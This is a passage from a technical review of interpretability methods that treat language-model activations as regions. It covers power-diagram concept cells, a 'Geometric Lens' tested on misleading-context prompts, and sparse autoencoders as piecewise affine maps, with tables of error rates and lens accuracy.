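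Second, the count doesn't show where along the path the gates flip. The last layer's activations may also stay nearly constant until the jump, and most of the gates could then flip at the jump. The border of a stable region would then consist of many polytope borders packed close together, much as the polytope lens predicts between inputs with different meanings. Counting the flips at each of the 50 steps would help show whether this happens.

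Still, stable regions predict that the output changes unevenly as α increases, which can't happen with a single linear map. If the output moved in proportion to α, the curve of relative change would have a slope of 1 everywhere, but some pairs reached slopes above 10. The effect of moving in a given direction therefore depends heavily on the starting point. The experiment doesn't test whether knowing an activation's region predicts the next token better than knowing its features.

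### Concepts as cells of the output layer

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as the set of final activations for which a given token has the highest score. These sets are the cells of a power diagram. If token j has output weights W_j and bias b_j, its cell has centre W_j/2 and radius b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. A category such as "pet" is a union of cells. At the final layer, a cell only identifies the token with the highest score, so it can't predict that token any better than the scores do.

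To compare definitions of a concept, they trained linear classifiers to separate words from two categories. The error rates, averaged over 500 runs, were:

| Model | Categories | Adjusted output vectors | Final activations | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animals and plants | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2 | Events and cognition | 21.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animals and plants | 8.7% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
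| Gemma-2-2B | Events and cognition | 21.8% | 22.6% | 20.6% |

Cells did best in three of four cases, but their lead never exceeded the spread between runs. The test also gives little evidence about the regions themselves. A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, so Ma and Wolfinger represent each cell by a point whose extra coordinate is its centre's squared length minus its radius. With their formulas, this coordinate equals −b_j. Most current models have no output biases, so the coordinate is zero for every token and adds no information to the token's output vector.

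The radii were more informative about hierarchy. Distance alone couldn't distinguish a broader term such as "Animals" from a narrower one such as "puppy", because it is the same in both directions. Ma and Wolfinger score whether one token's cell dominates another's by subtracting the squared distance between the centres from the difference between the radii. On Phi-2, this score identified members of the four categories with 59% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 51% for random words. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, accuracy ranged from 45% to 92%.

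The Geometric Lens extends the idea to earlier layers. It runs an activation from the middle of the model through the remaining layers, with every attention head attending only to the current token, and uses the highest-scoring output token as the label. Ma and Wolfinger justify this with their theorem about single-token transformers, which isn't exact for today's language models.

They tested the lens on prompts with misleading context. One describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, and then asks for the city where the Louvre is. The right answer is still Paris, but models usually name one of the other two cities. Ma and Wolfinger compared the models' own answers with what three lenses gave at layer 20. The logit lens applies the output layer directly to the activation, and Patchscopes inserts the activation into a different prompt. Averaged over sets of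 questions about Paris, London and Berlin, the share of right answers was:

| Model | Model's answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The Geometric Lens clearly recovers more of the right answers, which suggests that the models retrieve the fact before the misleading context overrides it. But the lens runs the model's own later layers with most of the attention removed, and never computes a region. Running those layers may explain its lead over the logit lens, which skips them. Ma and Wolfinger left out the Jacobian lens and lenses that need training, so the comparison doesn't show that regions beat the best methods based on linear maps. They also haven't yet tried to use their method to change a model's behaviour.

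### Sparse autoencoders as piecewise affine maps

Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding feature directions, but they also divide activation space into regions. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write one as

x̂ = W_dec·ρ(W_enc·x + b_enc) + b_dec,

where x is an activation from the language model and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function ρ sets most features to zero. It can be ReLU, JumpReLU (which keeps values above a chosen threshold) or TopK (which keeps the K largest). Once the set of active features is fixed, the whole formula is affine, so each set has its own region. For TopK, these regions are the cells of a power diagram.

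The output of a TopK or JumpReLU autoencoder can jump at the border between two regions, while the output of a ReLU autoencoder is continuous. For example, an autoencoder might have two features, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with output directions (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). At (0.2, 0.6), ReLU keeps only the first feature, and the reconstruction is (0.4, 0.4). Near (1, 0), ReLU keeps both features and reconstructs the input exactly. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the larger feature, so near (1, 0) it returns about (0.5, 0.5) just above the horizontal axis and about (0.5, −0.5) just below it.

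These borders belong to the autoencoder, not the language model, and crossing one doesn't necessarily change what the model does. Budd and colleagues also cite Heap and others (2025), who found that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers.

Budd and colleagues compare three ways to describe data by regions. The simplest, k-means clustering, replaces every point in a region with the region's average. The most accurate affine method also gives each region its own directions, which capture the variation inside it. A sparse autoencoder lies between the two because all its regions take their directions from one shared list. On 100 points in three clusters, a TopK autoencoder had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one direction per cluster.

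Sharing directions across regions reduces accuracy but gives each feature the same direction everywhere. If every region has its own directions, the first number in one region's code is unrelated to the first number in another's. An autoencoder with 16,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, has more than 10¹⁴⁵ possible combinations of active features, far too many to interpret one by one.

With far fewer regions, it becomes practical to give each region its own directions. Shafran and colleagues did this by fitting a mixture of factor analysers to Gemma-2-2B. The mixture outperformed a sparse autoencoder, which is the most direct evidence so far that regions can predict a language model's behaviour better than shared directions alone. However, its regions don't depend on where neurons switch.
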